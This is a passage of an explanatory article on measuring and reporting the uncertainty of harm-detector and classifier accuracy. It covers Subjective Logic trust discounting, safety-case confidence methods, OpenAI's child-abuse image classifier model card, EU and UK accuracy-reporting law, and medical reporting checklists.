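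They start from a model in Burton and Herd (2023), *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, which sorts uncertainty into three layers: the trained model, including its calibration; the data used to train and test it; and the task and the range of inputs the system will receive. A measured recall is unreliable if the test data are poor, and nobody can judge the data without a good description of the task. For a harm detector, the third layer would include the written policy and the languages and kinds of harm in live traffic.

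The worry behind all three layers is that the success rate in a test may differ from the one in operation. A simplified version of Herd and Burton's formula is

$$
\frac{\text{test items that pass}}{\text{all test items}} \approx \sum_i P(i)\, g(i)
$$

where $P(i)$ is how often input $i$ occurs in use, and $g(i)$ is 1 if the system behaves safely on that input and 0 if it doesn't. The two sides can differ because the test counts every item equally, while some inputs are far more common than others in use. They can also differ because passing a test isn't the same as behaving safely. A guard that flags a harmful answer after the user has read it passes the test.

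### From counts to an opinion

Herd and Burton use Subjective Logic, a system for reasoning with uncertain beliefs, to express how much they know about the right-hand side. Its basic unit is an "opinion" about a claim, such as "the detector catches a harmful message". An opinion consists of belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to one. It also has a base rate $a$, the probability one would give the claim without any evidence, usually 0.5.

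A test with $r$ successes and $s$ failures gives $b = r/(r+s+W)$, $d = s/(r+s+W)$ and $u = W/(r+s+W)$, where $W$ is the prior weight, normally 2. Ouattara and colleagues applied the same formulas to annotators' votes. The expected success rate is $b + a u$, so the base rate $a$ determines how much of the uncertainty $u$ counts in the claim's favour.

Suppose a detector catches 98 of 100 harmful messages. Belief is 98/102, or 0.961. Disbelief and uncertainty are each 2/102, or 0.020. The expected recall is 0.961 + 0.5 × 0.020, or 0.971.

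Every opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve over all the values the true recall could have. Its height at a recall of $x$ is proportional to

$$
x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1} \quad \text{with} \quad \alpha = r + aW, \quad \beta = s + (1-a)W
$$

In the example, $\alpha$ is 99 and $\beta$ is 3. The middle 95% of the curve's area runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. About 11% of the area lies below 95%, so there is about an 11% chance that the true recall is below 95%. The same method gives the credibility tutorial's 25% chance for 97 catches in 100. The Wilson interval for 98 out of 100 is also 93.0% to 99.4%, so for a single count Subjective Logic gives practically the same range as the standard formula.

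### Trust discounting

The new part is a rule called trust discounting, which lowers confidence in one measurement because of doubts about something else. Let $T$ be an opinion about whether the measurement deserves trust. The discounted opinion is

$$
b' = b_T\, b \qquad d' = b_T\, d \qquad u' = d_T + u_T + b_T\, u
$$

Belief and disbelief shrink by the same factor, and whatever they lose becomes uncertainty.

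If belief that the 100-message test is trustworthy is 0.9, belief in the recall falls to 0.865, disbelief falls to 0.018 and uncertainty rises to 0.118. Solving the formula for $u$ for the number of observations gives $W(1-u)/u$, which is 15 here. A belief of 0.9 in the test therefore makes 100 messages count for as much as 15.

### The traffic-sign experiment

Herd and Burton trained an image classifier on a public dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They looked at construction signs because an automated driving system that misses one may fail to hand control back to the driver. The test set had 12,629 images, 480 of them construction signs. The classifier recognised 470 and missed 10, a recall of 98%.

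They first turned these counts into an opinion, then discounted it by an opinion about the classifier's calibration, based on its Brier score of 0.004 for construction signs. Finally, they discounted the result by the test data's coverage, meaning the share of listed combinations of conditions (such as night, rain and an icy road) that appear in the data. They tried coverage values from 99.999% down to 90% instead of measuring it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their opinions.

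| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Lower end of 95% range | Equivalent number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 96% | 480 |
| + calibration | 0.971 | 0.021 | 0.009 | 95% | about 220 |
| + 99% coverage | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 93% | about 100 |
| + 90% coverage | 0.873 | 0.019 | 0.108 | 78% | 16 or 17 |

Herd and Burton recommend using the lower end of the range as a conservative estimate. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, the research institute Fraunhofer IKS's own summary of the work, gives the same 96% for sample size alone and about 95% once calibration is included, while the original paper gives 95.6% and 94%. The paper describes its ranges as 95% intervals, but they match the 99% intervals of the Beta distributions, which would explain the difference.

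The calibration step also contains a slip. The printed opinion has an uncertainty of 0.0002, but the paper's formula gives 2/482, or 0.004. With that value, the lower end of the 95% range would be about 94%.

### Why should poor calibration lower the recall?

Herd and Burton justify the second step by saying that bad calibration may cause misclassifications, which would make the counts of hits and misses wrong and so bias recall. This isn't convincing when recall is measured on labelled items at a fixed threshold. The classifier recognised 470 of the 480 signs, whatever confidence it reported, and any misses caused by unreliable confidence are already counted among the other ten.

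If the team applied temperature scaling after the test, the classifier would give the same verdicts and still recognise the same 470 signs. But its Brier score could improve, and that would raise the "conservative" recall.

The Brier score also comes from the same 480 images as the recall, and each missed sign makes the Brier score worse. The method therefore counts the ten misses twice, first as failures that lower the recall and then as a reason to trust the recall figure less.

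Calibration would matter if someone estimated recall from the scores without labels, as in the method of Kivimäki and colleagues, or if the operator set the threshold by reading scores as probabilities. Badly calibrated classifiers may also tend to lose more recall on new data, but the size of the discount would then have to come from measurements of that loss, which Herd and Burton don't have. They acknowledge that their distributions express "subjective trust" and that further work has to show how well these capture the real statistical uncertainty.

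### What discounting does to the evidence

The calibration step removes more than half of the evidence, although Fraunhofer IKS calls the calibration very good. A larger test would barely help, because with the same Brier score even a million construction signs would count as fewer than 450. Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, criticise the discounting rule for this kind of result. They show that when the second opinion rests on far more evidence than the first, the rule discards practically all of the second opinion's evidence. Their alternative multiplies the evidence counts by a factor that reflects trust. If that factor were 0.995, the 480 signs would count as about 478.

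Discounting is also the wrong tool for errors with a known direction. In an earlier example, label errors gave a perfect detector a measured recall of 32%. If an evaluator gave those labels a trust of 0.5, the expected recall would rise to 41%, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the true 100%. Discounting can't correct the error because it leaves the ratio of belief to disbelief unchanged.

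The prior weight $W$ is another weak point. Škorić and colleagues show that a few natural requirements, such as full uncertainty when there is no evidence, lead to the formulas above but do not determine $W$. With 98 successes and 2 failures, raising $W$ from 2 to 10 lowers the expected recall from 97.1% to 93.6%. Herd and Burton accept that the right value of $W$ depends on the application.

The base rate can matter even more for a harm detector, because 0.5 is a strange starting guess for the false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 benign messages, 0.1% of traffic is harmful, and recall is 90%. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected false-alarm rate is 0.1% and precision is 47%. With a base rate of 0.01, the same test data give an expected false-alarm rate of 0.002% and a precision of 98%.

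Combining evidence from several sources is also difficult because the rule for adding opinions requires independent evidence. In an example by Škorić and colleagues, Alice partly trusts Bob, who has run two experiments on whether chocolate is medicinal. If she discounts each result for her limited trust in him and then adds them, her uncertainty is 0.345. If she adds the results first and then discounts the total, it is 0.449. The first figure is too low because she has counted her evidence about Bob twice. An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with two benchmarks that the same annotators labelled.

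### Would an ordinary Bayesian model do better?

Bayes' rule gives the Beta distribution for a success rate after $r$ successes and $s$ failures, if every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand. An evaluator can therefore model each source of error directly and combine them by simulation, without using Subjective Logic.

For example, suppose the 480 test images cover 90% of the construction signs that drivers meet, and nothing is known about recall on the other 10%. Even if the classifier missed all of those, overall recall would be about 88%. A Bayesian model that treats every recall on the unseen signs as equally likely gives a 95% range of about 88% to 98%. Discounting by 90% coverage gives a lower end of 78%, about 10 points below the recall if the classifier missed every unseen sign. Herd and Burton's coverage measure counts combinations of conditions, not how often each one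 occurs, so the comparison isn't quite fair to them. But it also means the 90% isn't the probability the formula needs.

A direct model needs an explicit assumption about how each problem changes the result, and evaluators often lack the data to support one. For instance, they may know that annotators rarely understand Taiwanese slang, but not how many labels are wrong. Subjective Logic lets them enter a rough judgment, but the precise figure it produces can hide how rough that judgment was.

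### Confidence in a whole safety argument

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other industries combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Its top claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on tests, analyses and expert judgment. Researchers have tried for decades to calculate how much confidence such an argument deserves.

Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve of these methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. For nine of the methods, they found examples where the method gave implausible results. One of the nine used Beta distributions and opinions of the kind described above.

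Their examples show how small changes to the argument affect the result. In one, a system has 21 hazards and good evidence that engineers have dealt with each. A method based on a theory that Subjective Logic also draws on gives the safety claim a sufficiency of 0.80. If the evidence for one hazard turns out to be very bad, sufficiency falls only to 0.77, because the good evidence for the other hazards hides the problem. If the analysts then describe 19 of the well-controlled hazards as one, sufficiency drops to 0.08, although the system and the evidence are the same. The same could happen with harm detectors, since the number of harm categories is largely a matter of choice.

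Graydon and Holloway also complain that inventors of such methods usually offer one worked example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled test. The later traffic-sign experiment fits that description.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, accept that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it computes. Their method asks how likely the system is to be safe if its assumptions hold and if they fail, and weights the two answers by how likely the assumptions are. In their example, the assumption is mainly that the camera works properly, which has an expected probability of 0.911. The expected recall is then 0.979. They assume no knowledge of what happens if the camera fails, which by itself gives an expected value of 0.5. Ordinary probability would combine these as

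$$
0.911 \times 0.979 + 0.089 \times 0.5 = 0.94
$$

But the paper reports 0.98, which implies that a camera failure makes almost no difference. The figure is probably this high because the rule replaces the unknown case's base rate of 0.5 with one derived mostly from the known case. The lower end of the range, 0.896, does reflect the missing knowledge, so a reader who saw only the expected value would be badly misled.

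Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use ordinary probability to measure confidence in an argument, but only after reviewers have checked that it is logically sound. One of their older rules adds up the doubts about each claim. Suppose a developer is 95% sure of each of four claims: that the labels are right, that the test resembles live traffic, that the operator will use the tested threshold and that the model won't change. The doubts add up to 20%, so confidence that all four claims hold is at least 80%, even if they depend on each other. If they are independent, it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

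Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend these rules for general use, because the result gets very low in a large argument and hardly depends on how the argument works. For example, two tests that check the same thing in different ways should raise confidence, but multiplying the confidence in each lowers it. Their new method uses different formulas for different kinds of support, and they say it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples.

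*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied the Assurance 2.0 approach to a safety case for an advanced general-purpose AI system. Respondents doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to single numbers.

### CUBICS: one opinion for each situation

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) present a newer method that does not use the discount and keeps the counts separate. They divide a system's operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy and night", and form an opinion for each. They tested the method on a detector of people and vehicles in photographs taken from cars.

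| Situation | People detected | People missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The combined figure looks extremely certain but gives little information about performance in fog. Herd and colleagues cite foggy dawns as a case where recall seems adequate and more testing is needed. Their result supports a stronger conclusion, because the Wilson interval for 5 out of 22 is 10% to 43%, well below the average.

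When Herd and colleagues raised the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9, expected recall barely changed for clear days but rose from 22% to 28% for foggy dawns, which is the desired effect. When a situation is uncertain, the method splits each result between the possibilities. If a photograph has an 80% chance of showing rain, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures for rain and 0.2 to those for dry weather.

They also combine the situations into one opinion, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, the combined opinion has the same expected recall of 65%, but its uncertainty is 21 times as high as in the simple total because it also accounts for limited data in rare situations. The method still assumes that recall within a situation stays constant over time and that the list of situations is complete, so the result would not reflect a new kind of fog or slang.

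### Would this work for harm detectors?

No published work appears to apply these methods to a harm detector. The experiments by Herd and his co-authors all concern road traffic. Ouattara and colleagues scored datasets of photographs of everyday objects, and their scoring doesn't show how much a doubtful label should lower confidence in a detector's recall.

CUBICS would be the easiest to transfer, with languages and kinds of harm replacing weather and time of day, but the number of cells would be a problem. Ten languages, eight kinds of harm and three formats make 240 cells, and 100 harmful items for each would mean 24,000 in total. At a prevalence of 1%, an operator would have to label at least 2.4 million randomly chosen items to find that many, and far more to fill the rarest cells. In practice, an operator would have to merge cells or sample some of them separately.

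A combined figure is also a single number, so it has the same weakness as F1. In the traffic-sign example, 480 images with 90% coverage and good calibration produce almost the same opinion as 16 or 17 images with no discount. The first team needs images of the missing conditions and the second needs more images, but neither could learn that from the final opinion. The opinion also covers only recall, not false alarms.

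## What do developers publish, and what does the law require?

Outsiders can calculate a detector's confidence interval, or its precision at a given prevalence, only if the developer publishes the necessary figures. Developers of child-safety classifiers published very little until 16 November 2026, when OpenAI released a free classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. It came with a model card, a public document that describes a model's uses, data, performance and limits. ROOST calls it the first model card for any classifier of its kind.

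### The data behind OpenAI's card

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes its classifier as the first widely available one with a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives companies' reports of child sexual abuse material, helped train and evaluate the classifier.

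That help matters because possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so a developer can't collect its own test set. Some developers avoid the problem by combining a nudity detector with an age estimator. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that this method can miss abuse when the child's face is not visible or the nudity is not explicit. OpenAI used real material from past cases, which NCMEC kept under controlled access.

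Past cases are still a selected sample. ROOST points out that hotline figures reflect how much abuse material companies detect and report, not how much exists. If current tools miss some kinds of image, those kinds will probably be scarce in the case files. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of familiar kinds of abuse image and 50% of the missed kinds. If the missed kinds make up 5% of the case files but 30% of real abuse images, recall is 88% when tested on the case files and 78% in use.

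The card reports an offline evaluation on labelled images that OpenAI kept out of training and an online evaluation on images that people uploaded. It also explains why precision can differ greatly between the two. A large part of the reason is that precision depends on prevalence, as Bayes' rule shows, and abuse images are far rarer among uploads than in a test set built to contain them.

### What "48% fewer flags" can and cannot show

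In the online evaluation, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America reports that an image flagged by the new classifier was about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from OpenAI's estimate, because if correct flags stay the same while total flags fall to 52% of their previous number, precision is 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as high.

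Neither figure gives the precision. The table shows what the comparison would mean for different starting points if both tools found the same number of abusive images.

| Precision of the old tool | Precision of the new one | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 25% | 48% | 64% |
| 50% | 96% | 96% |

In the first row, reviewers would still see 51 harmless images for every abusive one, down from 99. In the last row, they would see almost no harmless images. A company planning how many reviewers to hire needs to know which row applies to it.

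The comparison gives some information about recall without OpenAI having to search unflagged uploads. The total number of abusive images is unknown but the same for both tools, so if they found equally many, their recall is equal, though it could be 90% or 40%.

The two tools may also have found different images. Suppose each finds 80 abusive images and 65 of these are the same. An operator who ran both would find 95, so it would make sense to keep the old tool as well. The new tool caught 65 of the 80 images the old tool found, or 81%, which is a rough estimate of the new tool's recall. This estimate is probably too high, because images that one classifier detects easily are often easy for another to detect.

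It would also help to know which tool the new classifier replaced. In 2025, OpenAI was screening uploads with a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, but Newsroom America doesn't name the existing tool in the comparison.

Three early partners reported results, each using a different measure. At fal, which hosts AI models that generate images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This figure is the classifier's precision for only the flags with the highest scores. The video service invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on its rules for bans as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This figure is the recall for one kind of material, and its margin of error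 depends on the number of cases.

### A recall of 61% for one group

The card breaks down recall by the estimated age, race and sex of the child. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal flagged about 61.3% of abuse images in which the child was tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of images in the first group and 9.7% to 15.5% in the others, a miss rate two and a half to four times as high.

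Overall recall would hide nearly all of this. If one in ten test images were tagged as Black and recall on the rest were 87%, overall recall would be 84%.

Rodriguez and colleagues report the percentages but not the number of images they are based on. The smallest sample that can produce 61.3% is 19 correct flags out of 31. The table gives the Wilson interval for that sample size and two larger ones.

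| Images tagged as Black in the test | 95% interval for a recall of 61.3% |
|---|---|
| 31 | 44%–76% |
| 100 | 52%–70% |
| 1,000 | 58%–64% |

Even with 31 images, the upper end is below 84.5%. The other groups' figures have their own uncertainty, but chance in the choice of images probably doesn't explain a gap this large if the images are independent. Abuse images may not be, because offenders often take many photographs of the same child in the same room. The card has a section on deduplication, but removing copies doesn't make the remaining pictures from one series independent. If the images tagged as Black came from only a few series, one difficult series could account for much of the gap.

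The race tags are another source of error. Rodriguez and colleagues note that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, which an image classifier responds to. Random mistakes in the tags would tend to make the gap look smaller than it is. If one in ten images tagged as Black actually showed a child from a group with 87% recall, recall on the correctly tagged images would be 58%.

Nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their developers have not published comparable results. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar gaps elsewhere, and some evidence supports this. Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* describes research by Claudia Peersman of the University of Bristol and her colleagues, who found that existing tools frequently do worse on victims from underrepresented backgrounds. Classifiers trained on other collections,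 such as the British police's database of abuse images, may have different weaknesses.

The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children and that OpenAI has not yet tested the classifier on video. For a service that mainly hosts short videos, the lack of video testing may matter more than any of the percentages.

To judge how far to trust the card's figures, a reader would also want confidence intervals, the number of images in each group, a measure of calibration, and how often the people who labelled the images agreed. ROOST's summary of the card mentions none of these, but the card itself may include them.

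### Documentation for other detectors

OpenAI's information sheet for its general moderation model contains none of the four. It also does not state how common each kind of harm is in the test data, and its figures for the area under the precision-recall curve mean little without that information.

OpenAI dates the sheet June 2026, but the evaluations are from September 2024. The figures are for text only, although the model also accepts images in six of the categories. OpenAI says accuracy improved across forty languages but gives no figure for any of them. On bias, it reports that 69,000 synthetic examples raised an earlier version's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This shows that the model got better at detecting hate, but not whether it still flags harmless sentences about some groups more often than others.

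The sheet has one advantage over the card for abuse images, which is that it links to its test set of public data. Anyone can therefore count the items in each category, calculate the missing intervals and run another detector on the same texts. Abuse images can't be shared like this, so it is more important that the developer publishes the counts.

Some guards apply a customer's own policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes an internal test in which one such guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, receives several policies at once. The guard scores a point for an item only if its verdict matches the reference label under every policy. It scored higher on this measure than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model.

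The measure is strict, and the score depends heavily on how many policies each item is checked against. A guard that is right 95% of the time on each policy, with independent errors, would score 95% with one policy, 77% with five and 60% with ten. A developer who saw this guard's 77% on five policies and chose another guard that scored 90% on one would pick the worse guard. The measure also counts one false alarm under one policy the same as missing violations of every policy, so it hides the type of error even more than F1 does.

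Documentation can also make scores look more meaningful than they are. *CSAM Detection*, from the moderation company Hive, describes a classifier for images and video that Hive offers with Thorn. It says that the classifier returns a confidence score for each class and that the scores add up to one, but scores can add up to one without being calibrated.

### Independent tests

If each developer tests on its own images, readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better classifier or an easier test. OpenAI's card therefore calls for shared, independent benchmarks. ROOST has started research, led by its first Scientific Fellow, Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of tools that detect abuse material. ROOST's post on the card describes this as work still to be done with OpenAI and others, and gives no results.

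In an earlier example from Britain, the government paid for five prototypes of tools to protect children in end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and the recipient can read a message. It asked REPHRAIN, a national research centre on online harm, to evaluate them. REPHRAIN writes in its *Evaluation Report* that this was, to its knowledge, the first independent and public evaluation of such tools. Peersman says the researchers wanted to look beyond accuracy, precision and recall, and one of their concerns was that someone could later reuse the data to analyse private communications for other purposes.

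ROOST also puts some pressure on developers through Coop, its free software for reviewing and reporting harmful content. Coop shows a model card for every outside detector users can connect to it. If the developer has published nothing, users see empty fields.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

Most of this disclosure is voluntary, but European law requires some figures. Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, online services that moderate content must report on their automated tools at least once a year, though most small companies are exempt. The report must describe each tool's purpose and safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

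A percentage with no explanation would therefore not be enough. But the Article doesn't define accuracy or the rate of error, so a platform can choose among very different figures. The table uses the earlier detector, which screened 10,000 messages, missed 10 of the 100 harmful ones and raised 198 false alarms.

| Possible meaning of "rate of error" | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that are wrong | 2.1% |
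| Share of benign messages that the detector flags | 2% |
| Share of harmful messages that it misses | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 69% |
| Share of flags that the platform reverses on appeal | 7% |

The last row assumes that one in ten wrongly flagged users appeals and that all of these appeals succeed. An error rate based on successful appeals depends on how many people appeal, so a more discouraging appeals form would lower it. It also leaves out misses, since users don't appeal when their harmful messages stay up. The figure is still tempting for a platform, because it already has the data and needs no extra labels.

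Nothing in the wording of Article 15 obliges a platform to estimate its misses by stratified sampling, as Wei, Zufall and Jia propose.

Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break the accuracy indicators down by each of the EU's 24 official languages. This would reveal a detector that works well in English and badly in Maltese, if the samples are large enough. Checking 500 flags per language takes 12,000 labels. Measuring recall takes far more labels, because harmful items are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, finding 100 harmful items in each language by random sampling takes 240,000 labels.

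The European Commission has since set common templates for the reports, and the first reports to use them were due in early 2026. The templates put the figures in the same place in each report, but the figures are comparable only if the platforms count the same errors over the same kind of sample.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act also sets accuracy requirements in Article 15, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the developer must state that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Ordinary content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Article doesn't cover most harm detectors. It might cover a detector that police use in criminal investigations, depending on the detector's exact task.

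Where the duty applies, the instructions must include more than "97% accurate". Article 13 requires them to cover the circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, performance on the specific groups of people the system is meant for. A recall of 61% for one racial group would be an obvious figure to include. Neither Article requires a confidence interval or the size of the test set.

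These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses.

### Britain's minimum standards of accuracy

The UK's Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse or terrorism content. An accredited tool must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government approves and publishes on Ofcom's advice. Ofcom or a body it appoints accredits the tools, so a developer can't qualify just by publishing its own accuracy figure.

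The Act sets no figure, and a single figure would not be enough, because a tool can meet a minimum accuracy by flagging nothing or a minimum recall by flagging everything. A workable standard would limit both misses and false alarms for a stated kind of material, and require a test large enough to show that the tool stays within those limits. In a consultation that began in December 2024, Ofcom considered auditing the developer's evidence, alone or alongside independent performance tests. Only independent tests would let Ofcom compare tools on the same material.

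Ofcom's rules on hash matching are separate from these standards. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that new rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services. (The IWF, or Internet Watch Foundation, is a British charity that finds such images and works to get them removed.) Ofcom's new rules do not specify how accurate a classifier for new images should be.

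### Error reports under the EU's temporary scanning rules

A temporary EU law of 2021 set the most specific reporting duty. It allowed providers of messaging and email services to scan private communications for child abuse despite the EU's rules on confidentiality. Providers that did so had to publish a yearly report with the number and ratio of false positives for each technology, the steps they took to limit errors, and the error rate they achieved.

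This law required providers to report the number of errors as well as the ratio, so a percentage alone would not have satisfied it. From those two figures, a reader can work out the sample size and then the interval. But the law didn't specify the ratio's denominator. If a provider scans 100 million images and 1,000 of its 10,000 flags are wrong, the errors are 10% of the flags or 0.001% of the images. The law also didn't require providers to report misses.

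The law lapsed when an extension ran out on 3 April 2026. The duty to report errors was a condition of the permission to scan, so it lapsed too. The IWF is campaigning to have the detection laws restored.

The EU has also been debating a permanent regulation that could require services to scan. Wilde (2026), in *One Law, Two Problems*, argues that the proposal wrongly treats known and new images alike. Results for known images can be checked against a list, but she writes that nobody has the labelled examples needed to test the false-alarm rate for new ones, so nobody can check a claim about performance.

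This claim is too strong, because the false-alarm rate is measured on harmless images, which are plentiful. Wilde herself cites rates of 5% to 7% for research classifiers at a cybercrime unit in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. Those classifiers sort seized evidence, where a miss is the more serious error, so their developers accepted more false alarms. Reviewers can also measure precision by checking what a classifier flags, as fal's reviewers did.

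Her argument is much stronger for recall. To measure it, an evaluator needs abuse images that the classifier failed to find, including kinds that nobody has thought to look for. Wilde cites a result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 after working with Alan Turing. The share of a population that belongs to kinds missing from a random sample roughly equals the share of sampled items that are the only one of their kind in the sample. If 20 of 1,000 randomly sampled abuse images are each the only one of their kind, about 2% of all abuse images belong to kinds that the sample lacks. The estimate doesn't show what those images look like, and it can go out of date when offenders change their methods.

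Wilde also describes an error that none of these measures counts. In 2024, prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people reported to them had done nothing wrong. Someone had hijacked their social media accounts and posted abuse material, which automated detection then flagged. The flags were correct about the images, so a test of the detector would count them as true positives. But a prosecutor still had to read each case before dropping it, and the unit's 13 prosecutors completed about 14,800 investigations in 2025.

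For known images, Wilde proposes that providers regularly publish performance measured on unfiltered traffic. For new images, she would allow no scanning order until someone has registered a plan for testing the classifier. The plan would have to state who will establish the correct labels, how and when, and what they will compare the results with. One feasible test would use abuse images that investigators discovered after the developer finished training. These would be new to the classifier, but the test would still leave out images that investigators had not found.

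## What should a full report on a harm detector contain?

Developers of harm detectors can draw on existing reporting formats. Machine-learning researchers have proposed templates for documenting models and datasets, and medical researchers have detailed checklists for reporting how well a diagnostic test works. A harm detector resembles a diagnostic test, with harm in place of the disease and the reference label in place of the confirmed diagnosis.

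### Four existing templates

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes the model card, a document of one or two pages with nine sections. In it, the developer states what the model is for, gives the threshold and the reason for choosing it, and breaks results down by group and by combinations of groups, such as age and sex. For classifiers, the paper recommends listing the false-alarm rate, the miss rate, the share of flags that are wrong and the share of unflagged items that are harmful. It also recommends confidence intervals where possible.

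"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards, one of which describes a harm detector, Perspective API's toxicity classifier. That card includes a warning against fully automated moderation and shows that the first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the fifth performed more equally across groups. But its only performance measure is a variant of AUROC, so a moderator couldn't tell from the card how many harmless comments about gay people the classifier would flag. The other card, for a smile detector, gives a threshold, all four error rates and 95% confidence intervals.

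The test data need their own documentation. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) models this on the sheets of operating characteristics and test results that come with electronic components. A datasheet explains why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also lists labelling and maintenance among a datasheet's topics. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reproduces questions that include whether the data are a sample from a larger set. The answer helps determine whether a confidence interval from a harm detector's test applies to real traffic or only to more items like those in the test.

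*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist of 27 main items for studies of medical models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Researchers have to justify the size of the test, describe how the training and test data differ, and give confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. The checklist includes calibration among the things to measure. If the reference labels depend on judgment, researchers also have to describe the qualifications and demographic characteristics of the people who made them, which would be useful for hate speech. However, the item on thresholds applies only to studies that develop a model, so a team that tests somebody else's model can leave the threshold out.

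STARD-AI is a guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, and more than 240 people helped choose its contents (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). It requires researchers to report the full confusion matrix, the threshold, and whether they fixed that threshold in advance. They also have to report whether cases are as common in the data as they would be in use, and whether the people who assigned the reference labels could see the test's results. None of the guideline's 40 items mentions calibration, so a developer who wants to cover calibration as well as the confusion matrix needs both medical checklists.

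A checklist doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. One study's filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has empty boxes for the sample size and for the analysis of errors and bias.

### Do checklists improve reporting?

Evidence from medicine suggests that reporting checklists help only a little. In 2016 the journal *Radiology* made reporting checklists mandatory, including an earlier version of STARD. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023) compared 39 studies from 2015 with 27 from 2019 in *Has the quality of reporting improved*, and found that the median number of items reported rose from 18.0 to 19.5 out of 29. *STARD 2015* cites a similar average gain of 1.4 items after the first version of the checklist appeared in 2003.

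Some items improved much more than others. The share of studies with a diagram of how patients moved through the study rose from 38% to 96%. By 2019 every study reported accuracy estimates with a measure of uncertainty, but only 3 of the 27 included a confusion matrix.

*TRIPOD statement* (Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues, 2020) compares 70 articles published in leading medical journals before and after the original TRIPOD checklist of 2015. The share of checklist items reported hardly changed, rising from 74% to 76%. The share of articles that reported calibration rose from 66% to 87%, but with so few articles, the 95% interval for this increase runs from about 1 to 41 percentage points. Articles that cited the checklist were no more complete than those that didn't, so the checklist may not have caused the improvement.

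Newer research shows the same problem. *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) checked 522 abstracts about AI models in orthopaedics. Confidence intervals appeared in 18.7% of abstracts before TRIPOD+AI and 16.6% in the 18 months after it. Many of the later studies must have been under way before the checklist came out, so this was an early test. Many papers also omit calibration. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reviewed 75 studies of sepsis and found a usable AUROC in 64 but calibration in only 38. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, 11 of 91 studies mentioned following TRIPOD, and only a minority assessed calibration.

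*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* separated the effect of a checklist from other changes in the field, which before-and-after comparisons can't do. Researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts on animal experiments submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups, and the journal asked the authors in one group to complete a checklist. No manuscript in either group met every requirement. Only the description of how the animals were kept improved, from 52% to 74%. The reviewers assessed 108 items, so a much shorter list might work better, but the trial is good evidence that simply asking for a long one achieves little.

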